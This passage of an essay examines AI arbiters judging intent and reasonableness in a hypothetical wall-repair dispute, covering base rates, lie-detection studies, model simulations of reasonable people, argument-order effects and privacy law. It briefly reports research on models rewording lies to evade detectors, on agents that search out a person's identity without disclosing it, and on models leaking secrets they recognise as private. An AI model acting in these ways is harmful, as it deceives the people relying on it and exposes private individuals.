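### Half the flags can be wrong

Suppose one in ten builders knowingly overcharges, and a model flags 90% of them and 10% of the honest ones. Among 1,000 builders, it would flag 90 who knowingly overcharge and 90 who are honest, so half of its flags would be wrong, as with the imperfect mind-reading machine described earlier.

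In general, if a share *p* of people are guilty, and the model flags a share *h* of the guilty and a share *f* of the innocent, the chance that a flagged person is guilty is

**p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)**

To be right about three-quarters of the builders it flags, the model could flag at most 30 of the 900 honest builders, or about 3.3%. To be right about ten in eleven, the share that Blackstone's ratio implies for a criminal conviction, it could flag at most 9 of them, or 1%.

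A second opinion helps only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If an independent test with the same accuracy also flagged the builder, the chance of guilt would rise from 50% to 90%. Asking the same model again is not an independent test, nor is asking another model that is likely to misread the same ambiguous text. Ben's receipts from the builders' merchant would be better because they are a different kind of evidence.

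The same arithmetic applies to the 70% estimate in the wall dispute. Suppose the model's estimate was 50% before it read the file. Then 70% means the evidence is 7/3 times as likely if Ben knew what Ana wanted as if he didn't. If only one in ten builders in his position would have known, the same evidence supports an estimate of only about 21%. An arbiter should therefore ask what starting estimate the model used.

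Usually nobody knows the right starting assumption. Builders whose customers take them to arbitration may be more dishonest than builders in general, or just worse at explaining their prices. The share who overcharge knowingly may also differ between a service for large commercial claims and one for household repairs, so a model that works well in one could accuse too many people in the other.

### Estimates that nobody can check

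The estimate of 70% is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that the person did know in about seven out of ten cases given that estimate. Checking this requires many cases in which the truth is known, and lawsuits seldom provide them. A judgment records what a court decided, which may differ from what was in the person's mind. A model trained on past judgments may therefore learn to predict judges accurately and reproduce their mistakes. Cases that end in a confession are more informative but unusual, and even a confession can mislead, as the jurors in Goetz's trial seem to have thought.

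Experiments on lying come closer to measuring how well models infer intent, because the researchers know who lied. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) describes twelve studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, judged whether people were telling the truth. Its highest accuracy was 57.7%. In one study, it recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths (MSUToday, 2025), so it called about four in five honest people liars. At those rates, if one speaker in ten were lying, only about 10.6% of its accusations would be right, barely better than accusing people at random.

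Other models have had the opposite fault. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) found that models of the GPT-4 generation judged 67–99% of messages to be true, compared with 59–64% for people. The people were right only 50–53% of the time, so human arbiters have little reason to trust their instinct for spotting liars.

*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) suggests that a model's instructions can determine whether it tends to believe or doubt people. Models judged between 32.2% and 88.1% of statements truthful, depending on which psychological theory of deception the researchers gave them, and overall accuracy was 54.6%. A platform could therefore make its arbiter more suspicious or more trusting by changing a paragraph of the prompt, without making it noticeably more accurate, and the parties might never know about the change.

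These experiments test lie detection, which is not quite what the wall dispute requires, because Ben may have known what Ana meant without ever saying anything false about it. A better test for an arbiter would use disputes with a known answer. Researchers could hire pairs of people to negotiate small jobs by text, privately tell some of the "builders" what the customer wanted, and let both sides argue about the bill afterwards. They could then compare a model's estimates with what each builder had known, and separately check whether it was equally reliable for people writing in a second language. Participants playing for small sums would still behave differently from someone who stands to lose $8,100.

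### Messages written to look innocent

Ben might text his brother, "She wants the whole wall rebuilt, so that's what I'm doing," because he expects a dispute, much as the farmer texts her sister to keep a way out of her contract. If Ben also chooses which messages to submit, he can leave out the one where he jokes about the price.

AI tools make it easier to disguise lies. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) reports that lies often passed an automated lie detector after a language model had reworded them. An honest party may use the same tools to tidy up a clumsy email, so polished wording is not good evidence of honesty or dishonesty.

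A driving experiment suggests that an agent's committed actions are better evidence of its intent than its first movements, which can be faked. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (2026) tests whether models can infer what another road user is about to do. In the hardest version, the other agent may feint, starting a move that it does not intend to complete. The success rate of Qwen3-30B, which reacted to the first visible movement, fell from 0.90 to 0.40, and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 0.90 to 0.60. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, stayed near 1.00, apparently because it waited until the other agent had committed itself.

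The equivalent in a dispute is to give more weight to acts that would have been harmful or pointless for someone with the opposite intention. A text to a brother is easy to send whatever the sender intends. If Ben had turned down another job because he expected the wall to take three weeks, that would be better evidence that he planned to rebuild it, though he could have planned that while knowing Ana wanted plaster. Sending her a written price of $9,000 before he started would be better still, because it would have given her a chance to stop him, as the photographs of the half-demolished wall did.

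Staging also makes the base-rate problem worse. Suppose half of the dishonest builders whom the model would have caught learn to write convincing messages. The model now flags the other 45 and still flags 90 honest builders, so only a third of its flags are right. Honest builders who never thought to leave a helpful record may also start to look suspicious beside those who did.

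## How well AI models estimate what is reasonable

To avoid relying on messages that may be staged, an arbiter could ask what a reasonable builder would have understood and done, instead of what Ben knew. It would still have to make an estimate, but researchers can check this one more easily than an estimate of what Ben knew, because they can describe the wall dispute to 500 people and ask them what was reasonable. Several researchers have compared people's answers to such questions with those of language models.

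### What people do, or what they should do

Lawyers disagree about what the arbiter should estimate. Some think "reasonable" describes what people ordinarily do, so if most builders in a town dig without checking for pipes, Ben may too. Others think it describes what people should do. Judge Learned Hand took the second view in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios. He accepted that reasonable care is usually the care people ordinarily take, but held that some precautions are so important that a whole trade can be at fault for neglecting them.

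Tobia (2018) argues that what is reasonable depends partly on what people usually do and partly on what they should do. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026), Tobia asked more than 200 people about thirteen quantities, such as how many weeks late a building project finishes. The amount people called reasonable tended to fall between what they thought was average and what they thought was ideal. Someone who believes that projects usually finish eight weeks late, and ideally finish on time, might call a three-week delay reasonable. *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* (Tobia, 2026) adds that the evidence counts against two rival theories of how ordinary people judge reasonableness: that they intuitively weigh costs against benefits, and that they apply a demanding moral test.

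An arbiter therefore cannot find the reasonable amount just by counting what people do. A model would be too lenient if it learned only from how builders behave, and too strict if it learned only from safety manuals.

### Simulated people

Asking a model to decide a famous case proves little, because its training data may include the judgment. Showing it two versions of a new case side by side is not much better, because the comparison may reveal which answer the questioner wants. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) tried to avoid both problems by treating each new session with a model as a separate experimental subject. The sessions kept no memory of earlier ones, so Arbel could assign them at random to different versions of a story, as a drug trial assigns patients to a drug or a placebo. In many sessions, Arbel also gave the model a character to play, such as a 61-year-old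 married homeowner who leans Democrat.

Arbel used this method to repeat three published studies of human judgment, collecting nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. He mainly tested whether a change in the story moved the models' answers in the same direction as it had moved people's.

Jaeger (2021) reported the first study in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*. People read about accidents and rated, on a 21-point scale, how negligent someone was for not taking a precaution. Jaeger varied how many people normally took the precaution and whether it was cheap enough to be worth taking. The table shows how many points each change added to the rating.

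| Who rated | 90% of people take the precaution, not 10% | The precaution is worth its cost |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| Seven models, average | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| Mistral Medium, the closest model overall | 7.4 | 1.7 |

People cared mostly about custom, and the small effect of cost could have been due to chance. Six of the seven models also gave custom more weight than cost, though law textbooks stress cost. But on average, the effect of custom was about twice as large for the models as for people, and the effect of cost was about four times as large.

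Whether an arbiter goes by custom or cost could decide the claim for the cracked pipe. Hand's formula required Ben to use the $60 pipe detector, but if only one local builder in ten owns a detector, people like Jaeger's participants would probably be lenient. An arbiter told to apply the formula and one told to predict ordinary opinion could reach opposite results on the $2,000, although both would be using an objective standard.

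The second study, by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers, was about a customer who buys something only to earn reward points and plans to give the item to charity. In one version the clerk lies about what the item is, calling a camera a bicycle, and in the other he lies about the points. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much the lie mattered to the customer and how far the customer had consented.

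| Who rated, and which lie | How much it mattered | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| People, lie about the item | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| People, lie about the points | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| Models, lie about the item | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| Models, lie about the points | 6.4 | 2.4 |

People thought the lie about points mattered more, yet they saw more consent in that version. Seven of eight models showed the same odd pattern on consent, and Arbel counts this as a successful replication. The result is less reassuring for an arbiter, because a model can respond to the right facts in the right direction and still give the opposite verdict from people. On a scale with a midpoint of 4, people on average leaned towards saying that the customer misled about the points had consented, while the models leaned firmly towards saying that she had not.

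In the third study, a customer is promised, both by a salesman and in a flyer, that there is no fee, but the small print allows a charge of $2.99 for each payment. Both people and models rated a court as likely to enforce the fee. They gave lower ratings to whether the customer had consented to it, and the lowest to its fairness. Five of the eight models gave ratings closer to those of ordinary people than to those of legally trained people, though with so few models that could easily be chance.

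Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying "what tends to matter" than at measuring how much it matters. The models that came closest to people's judgments differed from study to study, so a platform cannot choose one model and rely on it for everything. Models also tend to reflect majority views, which may leave out minorities, and their training data stops at a certain date while opinions keep changing.

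The large number of sessions can also make the results look more certain than they are. The 5,529 usable answers in the negligence experiment came from only seven models. Asking the same model another thousand times gives a better estimate of what that model will answer, but not of what people think.

For these reasons Arbel wants courts to use models as "adjuncts, not arbiters", much as they use dictionaries. In Arbel's example, *Leonard v. Pepsico* (1999), a judge ruled that no reasonable person could have taken seriously a television advertisement offering a fighter jet for Pepsi points. The judge had no practical way to learn what the advertisement's teenage audience had thought. Simulated teenagers might have given her a reason to doubt her own impression, and she would have had to disclose the model and the prompts so that the parties could challenge them. If the American Arbitration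 Association's service followed this proposal, Ana and Ben could see how the AI had estimated what a reasonable builder would understand.

### Twenty-six models and 500 people

Patel and colleagues at Duke University compared the amounts that people and models call reasonable. They used Tobia's thirteen questions and twelve new ones, covering topics from interest rates to how long a 12-year-old can stay home alone. About half of the 500 people recruited online gave the reasonable amount, and the rest gave the ideal amount. Twenty-six models, released by six companies in 2024 or 2025, gave the reasonable amount twenty times for each question.

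The models' answers were usually within the range of human answers. Model and human answers differed statistically on 23 of the 25 questions, but only four of the gaps were very large. The models agreed with one another much more than people did. For example, when asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs, the models almost always answered 24 hours.

Several of the differences favoured governments or companies.

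| What is a reasonable amount? | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Ban on working for a competitor after leaving a job | 6 months | 12 months |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

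Other answers went the opposite way. Models tended to set a lower price than people did for a city permit to hold a demonstration. They also tended to allow a builder less than people did for unexpected costs on a $10,000 contract, and at least half of their answers to that question gave the same figure. The researchers did not design the questions to detect political or commercial bias, and they call this finding preliminary.

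Some of the gaps may exist because the models' answers reflect legal rules that are less familiar to the public. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, and several states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. Patel and colleagues think it unlikely that the models' training data contained ready answers to their questions, but these two figures match existing rules closely enough to cast doubt on that. If a statute sets the period, an arbiter should apply it. But a model may wrongly use a familiar American number in a place where the law says only "reasonable notice".

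The models' answers also resembled those of white, male, older and more educated people slightly more than those of other people. On a measure where 1 means an identical pattern of answers, the models scored 0.702 with white respondents and 0.686 with the others. The gap for education was similar, with 0.706 for more educated respondents and 0.687 for less educated ones, and the gap between men and women was less than 0.01. The gaps ran in the same direction for every company's models, but gaps this small would seldom change a result. The human groups differed clearly from one another on only three questions.

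The study's greatest limit is that its questions gave so little detail. Each was a single line, and the researchers told the models to answer with a number and no reasoning. A real arbiter would know whether the landlord wanted to repaint a cupboard or stop a flood, and a sensible model would not require 24 hours' notice for the flood. The study therefore measured the models' starting assumptions. These matter most when the parties submit little information, as may happen in a small claim where neither side has a lawyer.

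### The words of a rule and its purpose

Arbiters also have to apply rules other people wrote, such as a lease or a platform's terms of service. Suppose a household bans shoes indoors to keep the floor clean. A guest in brand-new shoes breaks the rule's wording but doesn't defeat its purpose, while a barefoot guest with muddy feet follows the wording but dirties the floor.

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) found in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* that people and models both gave weight to the wording and the purpose when judging such cases. To rule out memorised answers, the researchers wrote new stories after the first group of models had finished training. They expected the new stories to work like the old ones, but people and every model gave the wording slightly less weight in the new ones. That shared shift would be hard to explain by memorisation.

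The pattern held when the researchers reworded the instructions and reversed the rating scale. In the second group of models, the correlation between a model's average ratings and people's was typically about 0.91, and never below 0.77. This is good evidence that models can handle cases like that of Victor, the landlord whose weekly dinner-time inspections follow the words of the lease but defeat its purpose. However, the stories stated each rule's purpose, whereas Victor and his tenant would probably disagree about why the lease allows inspections.

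The models' answers again varied less than people's, even though the researchers had adjusted each model's randomness setting to match people as closely as possible. On a seven-point scale, the typical spread of answers to the same case was 1.16 points for people and about 0.6 for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus.

Another experiment shows a risk in asking a model to imitate ordinary people. People rely more on a rule's purpose when they have only four seconds to answer, and more on its wording when they have to wait fifteen seconds. The researchers gave models the same instructions about time, which didn't change how long the models could compute. The instructions had no effect on GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, but they shifted the answers of the newer and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash in the same direction as people's. The law's reasonable person is careful, so an arbiter should not reproduce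 the answers of somebody in a hurry.

### When the better advocate wins

The parties will argue to the model about what is reasonable, and they will increasingly use AI to write their arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how much the quality of the argument affects the result.

One study used fifteen appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four AI models wrote short arguments for each side, and models in twenty set-ups acted as judge. Each advocate was assigned to a side at random, so each should have won half the time if only the merits counted. Instead, the stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

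A judge should be open to persuasion to some extent, since one whom no argument could move would not be giving anyone a hearing. Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges on the same cases, so we can't tell whether the models were too easy to persuade. Two law graduates who compared the arguments agreed on which was better in only 100 of 180 pairs, so the models were not simply responding to a quality that any lawyer would see. If Ben pays for the best model and Ana uses a free one from two years ago, he may gain an advantage that has nothing to do with the wall.

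It is harder to justify letting the order of the arguments influence the result. When the researchers swapped which side came first, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. Some of these changes are ordinary inconsistency. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer in 11% of trials, but this may have nothing to do with order. Without any arguments to read, it gave its usual answer to a case about 92% of the time, so two runs could disagree by chance in up to 15% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so chance would explain disagreement in at most 6% of trials, but swapping the order changed 18% of its results.

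These cases were unusually close, and decisions in clearer ones should be more stable. A platform could also run every dispute in both orders and send it to a person if the results differ. It should be careful about hearing objections from one side after announcing a provisional view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 11% of the time when it saw only an argument against its earlier decision, and 55% of the time when it saw the decision followed by the same kind of argument.

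### One reasonable person for everybody

Chief Justice Tindal wanted one standard for everybody, and a single model would apply one more uniformly than any court has. If the model always treats 24 hours as reasonable notice, every landlord can learn that figure in advance. Holmes hoped judges would make the law predictable in this way by turning the general standard into specific rules.

A model that gives the same answer every time also repeats any mistake in every similar case. Suppose 1,000 former employees have contracts that ban them from working for a competitor for nine months, and that people would reject any ban longer than the one they call reasonable. In the Duke survey, the median person chose six months. If a different member of the public decided each dispute, we would expect at least half of the employees to win. A model that always answered twelve months would rule against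 all 1,000. Twelve months may be the better answer, but the public would have had no part in choosing it.

When human arbiters disagree, their conflicting decisions show higher courts and legislatures that a question is unsettled. A model that gives everyone the same answer hides the disagreement. It can also create evidence for its own answer. If landlords learn that 24 hours' notice always succeeds, they will stop giving 48, and a later model will identify 24 hours as the normal practice. Since people judge carelessness largely by custom, they may come to agree with the model.

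Using models from several companies might not restore the variety. Patel and colleagues cite research showing that different models give very similar answers to open questions, perhaps because their developers use overlapping data and similar training methods.

An objective test can still depend on the outlook of whoever applies it, as Moran complained about judges, and applying one outlook consistently does not make it impartial. An AI arbiter's view of the reasonable person can more fairly be called objective if the parties can check it against evidence outside the model. In the wall dispute, that evidence could be what local builders charge and which precautions they take. The arbiter should also tell the parties when it estimates that reasonable people would be closely divided, for example if four in ten builders would have read Ana's text as an order to rebuild.

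Large platforms can afford better checks than Ana and Ben can. Arbel cites an estimate that a survey costs the American government $65,000, which is far too much for a dispute over $8,100. But a platform that decides 10,000 disputes a year about landlords' notice could survey tenants and landlords for $6.50 a case, and correct the model if its estimate of 24 hours was far from what they expect. The survey would show the platform when it was departing from common opinion, and the platform would then have to give a reason. It would not settle what the rule should be, because a whole trade can be careless, as Hand said of the tugboats.

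## The privacy cost of inferring intent

A platform can ask landlords and tenants what notice they consider reasonable without reading anyone's private messages. An arbiter judging what Ben knew has more reason to read them. An objective test can also require private papers, as it did with the driver whose brakes were failing, but they are harder to avoid when judging intent.

Suppose that the night before he started work, Ben texted his brother Leo: "Can't make rent again. Did the clinic ring you back? Customer wants plaster but she'd never know." The last sentence is the best evidence in the case, but the first is about Ben's money and the second is about the health of Leo, who has no part in the dispute.

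### Four acts that can do harm

An arbiter that reads this message can do harm by collecting it, inferring something from it, using the inference in a decision, or disclosing it in the reasons. The legal scholar Solove (2005) made a similar division in *A Taxonomy of Privacy*. He thought nobody could say what privacy means, so he sorted the ways people damage it, including how they collect, process and spread information. His category of processing covers both inferring and using, but an arbiter can infer something without using it.

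Collecting the messages does harm even if none of them mention the wall. Ben loses control of years of conversation, half of it written by Leo, and a security breach at the arbiter's company could expose all of it.

Inference can expose a fact that nobody disclosed. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) retells a story about a priest who remarks that the first person to confess to him admitted a murder. At a party, a man greets the priest and mentions that he was the first person to confess to him. A guest who has heard both remarks can infer that the man committed the murder.

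The arbiter uses its inference when it rules that Ben can claim only $900, which may be fair. A platform would be much harder to defend if it stored "probably dishonest" in Ben's account and showed him to fewer customers for years. Disclosure is a separate matter, because if an award quotes the whole text, Ana learns that Leo is waiting to hear from a clinic.

A safeguard against one of these acts may not prevent another. Deleting the messages when the case ends does not remove a quotation from the award, and keeping the award confidential does not stop the platform from hiding Ben's listing.

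People seem to mind some of these acts more than others. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their chat histories. The users were more curious than upset, although most found at least one inference uncomfortable. Some disliked inferences that misrepresented them, and others wanted accurate ones kept hidden. The users were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the inferences than with the chatbot's provider using them. None of them had an opponent in the study, but Ben would learn what the model had concluded about him at the same moment as a customer who was refusing to pay him.

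### Messages between brothers

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why the recipient matters so much. It holds that people keep their privacy, even without secrecy, when information about them flows according to the legitimate norms of the setting where they shared it. A patient wants his doctor to send test results to the surgeon, but not to his employer. A full description of such a norm must specify five things.

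| | When Ben wrote to Leo | If an arbiter reads the message |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ben | Ben or Leo, because of the dispute |
| Recipient | Leo | The arbiter, the company that runs it and usually Ana |
| Subject | Ben, Leo and Ana | Ben, Leo and Ana |
| Type of information | Family news and talk about work | Evidence, mixed with family news |
| Terms on which it passes | In confidence | Under an order, or to win a case |

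The recipient and the terms have changed, so under Nissenbaum's theory reading the message is presumed wrong unless there are good reasons for it. Those reasons may come from the interests of the people affected, wider moral and political values, or the purpose of the setting. Patients who expect their doctors to pass on what they say may lie or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. Leo might likewise stop telling Ben about the clinic. But courts are also a setting with norms, and they have long made people produce letters they would rather hide. The theory seems to support giving the arbiter the sentence about plaster, which concerns work Ana is being asked to pay for, and holding back the other two.

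It also limits what an arbiter may work out from messages it has properly received. Nissenbaum rejects the argument, often made by companies, that they may infer whatever they like from data they obtained fairly. She cites a department store that worked out which customers were pregnant from what they bought. A customer who lets a shop record that she bought vitamins has not agreed to tell it about a pregnancy. Similarly, permission to search Ben's messages for evidence about a wall is not permission to estimate how much he drinks. Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded that the theory needs a sixth element, which is how the recipient uses the information. That would distinguish using information to decide Ana's claim from using it to rank Ben's listing.

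Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, warns that judges who applied the theory would tend to favour companies. When a technology is new, someone has to choose an older setting to compare it with. A platform's lawyers would compare its arbiter to a judge reading a file of evidence. Ben, without a lawyer, would have to explain why it is more like a stranger going through his phone. The platform can also refine its argument over hundreds of cases, while Ben makes his once. This objection is serious if arbiters work out the norms case by case, but weaker if a legislature sets them beforehand, for instance by ruling out the use of messages between relatives in small claims.

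### How much a model can learn from ordinary text

An arbiter that reads 4,000 messages to answer one question about plaster could use the same messages to answer many other questions. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight facts about each person, such as age, income and place of birth. In one of their examples, a commuter complained about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that the commuter lived in Melbourne, where drivers often make that manoeuvre.

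The best model's first guess about a user was right about 85% of the time, meaning that it agreed with the researchers' answer. The researchers had worked out their answers from the comments, sometimes with a search engine, and nobody checked them with the users. The models cost about a hundredth as much as people doing the same work and took about 1/240 of the time. They could still infer many of the facts after the comments had been run through standard anonymisation software.

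By 2026 researchers had moved from guessing facts about people to identifying them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They turned each user's posts into a profile without names or links, and gave it to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 users and named the wrong person for 25, at $1 to $4 per profile.

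These users had not been hiding, so they were probably easier to find than most. In a harder test, Lermen and colleagues used a different system to match accounts belonging to the same person in separate Reddit film communities. When they set it so that 99% of its matches would be correct, it found only 2.8% of the true matches.

Removing names from a document gives less protection than it appears to. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had answered questions publicly on Reddit. The five best set-ups identified 47–48% of them. The researchers then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews that models could identify. At least one model still identified 85.3% of the sample.

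Telling models to respect privacy reduced their accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found it while searching. An arbiter with web access could therefore look up the parties without saying so, and a platform should check the arbiter's searches as well as its answers.

The arbiter in the wall dispute already knows who Ana and Ben are, so re-identification matters more for Leo and for anyone who appears in a published award under a false name. Calling Leo "a relative" would not hide him from Ana if she knows that Ben has one brother. But the people in these experiments had left a lot about themselves online, and Leo may not have.

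None of the facts in these studies is an intention. Someone's age or home town can leave traces throughout their writing, but what Ben knew on one evening may appear in a single sentence or not at all. Even lasting traits differ in how easy they are to detect. *Hidden Signals in Language* (Agarwalla and Sayer, 2026) found that simple programs predicted gender and age from Reddit comments better than they predicted personality. An arbiter could therefore learn a lot about Ben's private life from his messages and still be unsure whether he knew what Ana wanted.

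Software can remove some personal details from a text before a model reads it. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rewrote Reddit posts to drop the details that the writer's point did not need. The share of personal facts that a model could infer fell from 65% to 35%, although its guesses about income were as good as before. However, rewriting is a poor way to prepare evidence, because it may remove the odd phrase that shows Ben was joking. Selecting the few relevant messages and leaving their wording unchanged would be safer.

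### Keeping private facts out of the reasons

Models can recognise private information and still disclose it. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) reports that researchers could tell almost perfectly from models' internal activity whether sharing something would break a privacy norm. The same models leaked private information in up to 42.5% of test scenarios.

In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) gave one model a secret and had another try to get it in conversation. The first model revealed the secret both to people who were entitled to know it and to people who were not. A mediation program would face this situation every day. Ben may tell it in confidence that he would settle for $4,000, and Ana will certainly ask what he would accept.

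*Say Something Else* (2026) suggests that an AI agent should ask how much information is enough for its purpose, instead of only deciding what to delete. An award could state that Ben knew Ana wanted plaster, quote the sentence that shows it, and leave out the clinic. Ben's rent is harder to leave out, because needing money is a motive for overcharging. If the arbiter relied on the rent, it has to tell Ben so that he can answer. The arbiter should rely only on what it is willing to show both parties, and leave out anything it did not rely on. It could still give them full reasons and publish a shorter version, so that Ben's other customers don't learn about his rent.

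### What the law already protects

The strongest protection is privilege, a right to keep certain confidential conversations out of evidence. It covers people who ask lawyers for legal advice and, in American federal courts, patients who talk to psychotherapists. The U.S. Supreme Court recognised the psychotherapy privilege in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). A police officer had shot a man dead, and the man's family wanted the notes of her counselling sessions for their lawsuit. The Court refused to let judges weigh privacy against the need for evidence in each case, because patients who cannot predict the result will not speak freely. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that people also take their troubles to parents, siblings, friends and bartenders, and that courts protect none of those conversations. Ben's texts to Leo are not privileged either.

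Settlement talks have their own protection. Under Rule 408 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, Ana could not use Ben's offer to take $4,000 as proof that his bill was wrong. In cross-border disputes, a 2008 EU directive generally prevents courts from making mediators testify about what they learned. These rules cover what people say while trying to settle, not documents that already existed, so Ben could not shield his text to Leo by showing it to a mediator. Legislators also had human mediators in mind. If a program mediated between Ana and Ben, failed, and then decided the case with the confidential conversations still in its memory, the rules would give them very little protection.

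Courts can order people to hand over documents, but within limits. In American federal courts, a party can demand only what is relevant, unprivileged and proportionate to the case, and the amount in dispute is one factor in deciding what is proportionate. In England, the usual disclosure rules do not apply to small claims, mostly those of up to £10,000, so Ana could not routinely demand Ben's messages there in a dispute over $8,100. In larger English cases, a party who receives documents through disclosure may normally use them only for that case until someone reads them out in open court.

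European data protection law restricts the use of some information because of what it reveals. Unless an exception applies, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data "revealing" matters such as ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and data about health or sex life. Bräutigam quotes the article in *What is in a name?*.

In August 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* that Article 9 of the GDPR covers any data "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive facts, as quoted in Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains that Lithuania required people who received public funds to declare their interests, including those of a spouse or partner, and published the declarations online. A partner's name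 can reveal someone's sexual orientation.

Ben's question about the clinic is therefore probably health data about Leo, and most long family chats must contain similar data. The GDPR has an exception that allows an arbiter to read such data when this is necessary for legal claims, and its preamble extends the exception to procedures outside court. But it would be hard to show that copying the whole phone was necessary.

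Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, reported that the European Commission dropped a draft change to the treatment of sensitive data before publishing its proposal to amend the GDPR. The campaign network EDRi found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft from the member governments also appeared to abandon changes to Article 22.

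Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with serious effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In 2023 the EU court held that calculating a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By analogy, Article 22 might apply to a model's estimate that Ben knew what Ana wanted, if a human arbitrator merely signed an award based on that estimate.

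The GDPR gives people much less power over conclusions drawn about them than over the data they supply. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, call inferences "economy class" personal data. They propose a new right for cases where an inference invades privacy, damages a reputation, or is hard to verify but supports an important decision. Whoever draws the inference would have to explain beforehand why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and whether the data and method are accurate and reliable. The person it describes could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

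An estimate that Ben knowingly overcharged Ana would qualify on every ground. The arbiter could easily show that the estimate was relevant, and it might justify using one text to Leo, though not everything on the phone. Reliability would be the hardest to show, because hardly anyone has tested models on disputes where the truth is known. Human judges also infer intent without proving their accuracy, but they give reasons, and people can usually appeal their decisions. The proposal would matter most for arbiters whose decisions nobody can appeal.

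Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. It would stop an employer from using an AI arbiter to detect anger in an employee's voice during a grievance hearing, but not from using one to work out what she meant in her emails. EU negotiators provisionally agreed on amendments to the Act in May 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The Commission's original proposal for those amendments did not change this ban.

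### What the messages are worth

Where the law leaves the choice open, an arbiter can weigh the benefit of reading private messages against the loss of privacy. Assume again that a reasonable builder would have taken Ana's text as an order to rebuild, so the decision about the $8,100 depends on what Ben knew.

Without the messages, the arbiter has a 30% chance of making a wrong finding. If they would cut that to 10%, the expected gain is

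**(0.30 − 0.10) × $8,100 = $1,620**

Suppose Ben would want $500 to make up for a stranger reading his messages, and Leo would want $400. The gain exceeds their combined loss by $720. But other people will write less freely once they know arbiters read such messages. TeachPrivacy, Solove's training company, lists this among the harms of surveillance, which can make people feel "creepy and inhibited".

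Suppose a platform with 200,000 users reads private messages in 1,000 disputes like this one each year. The net gain is then $720,000 a year, or $3.60 per user. If the average user would pay more than that to write to a brother without thinking about an arbiter, the policy does more harm than good.

These prices are invented, but the calculation shows which facts matter. One is the chance that the messages contain anything useful, which Ana cannot know beforehand. If there is only a one-in-four chance that the brothers discussed the wall, and finding no mention of it would prove nothing, the expected gain falls to $405, which is less than Ben's loss alone.

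A narrower search can reduce the loss of privacy. Suppose the arbiter asks only for messages about Ana or her wall from the week before Ben started work. It might miss something, so the chance of error falls only to 12%, rather than to 10%, and the gain is $1,458. If the narrower search cuts Ben's and Leo's combined loss from $900 to $200, it saves them $700 and reduces the gain from accuracy by $162. A program on Ben's phone could pick out the relevant messages so that the arbiter never received the others, though Ana would need some assurance that Ben had not tampered with the program.

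The $1,620 benefit also differs in kind from the costs, because an arbiter's mistake only moves the $8,100 to the wrong person, whereas nobody gains from Leo's embarrassment. An economist might count the benefit as less than $1,620, unless accurate decisions also discourage builders from cheating. Ana might count it as more, because losing $8,100 to a cheat with an arbiter's approval is worse than just losing $8,100.

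### Objections to the price, and the cost of not looking

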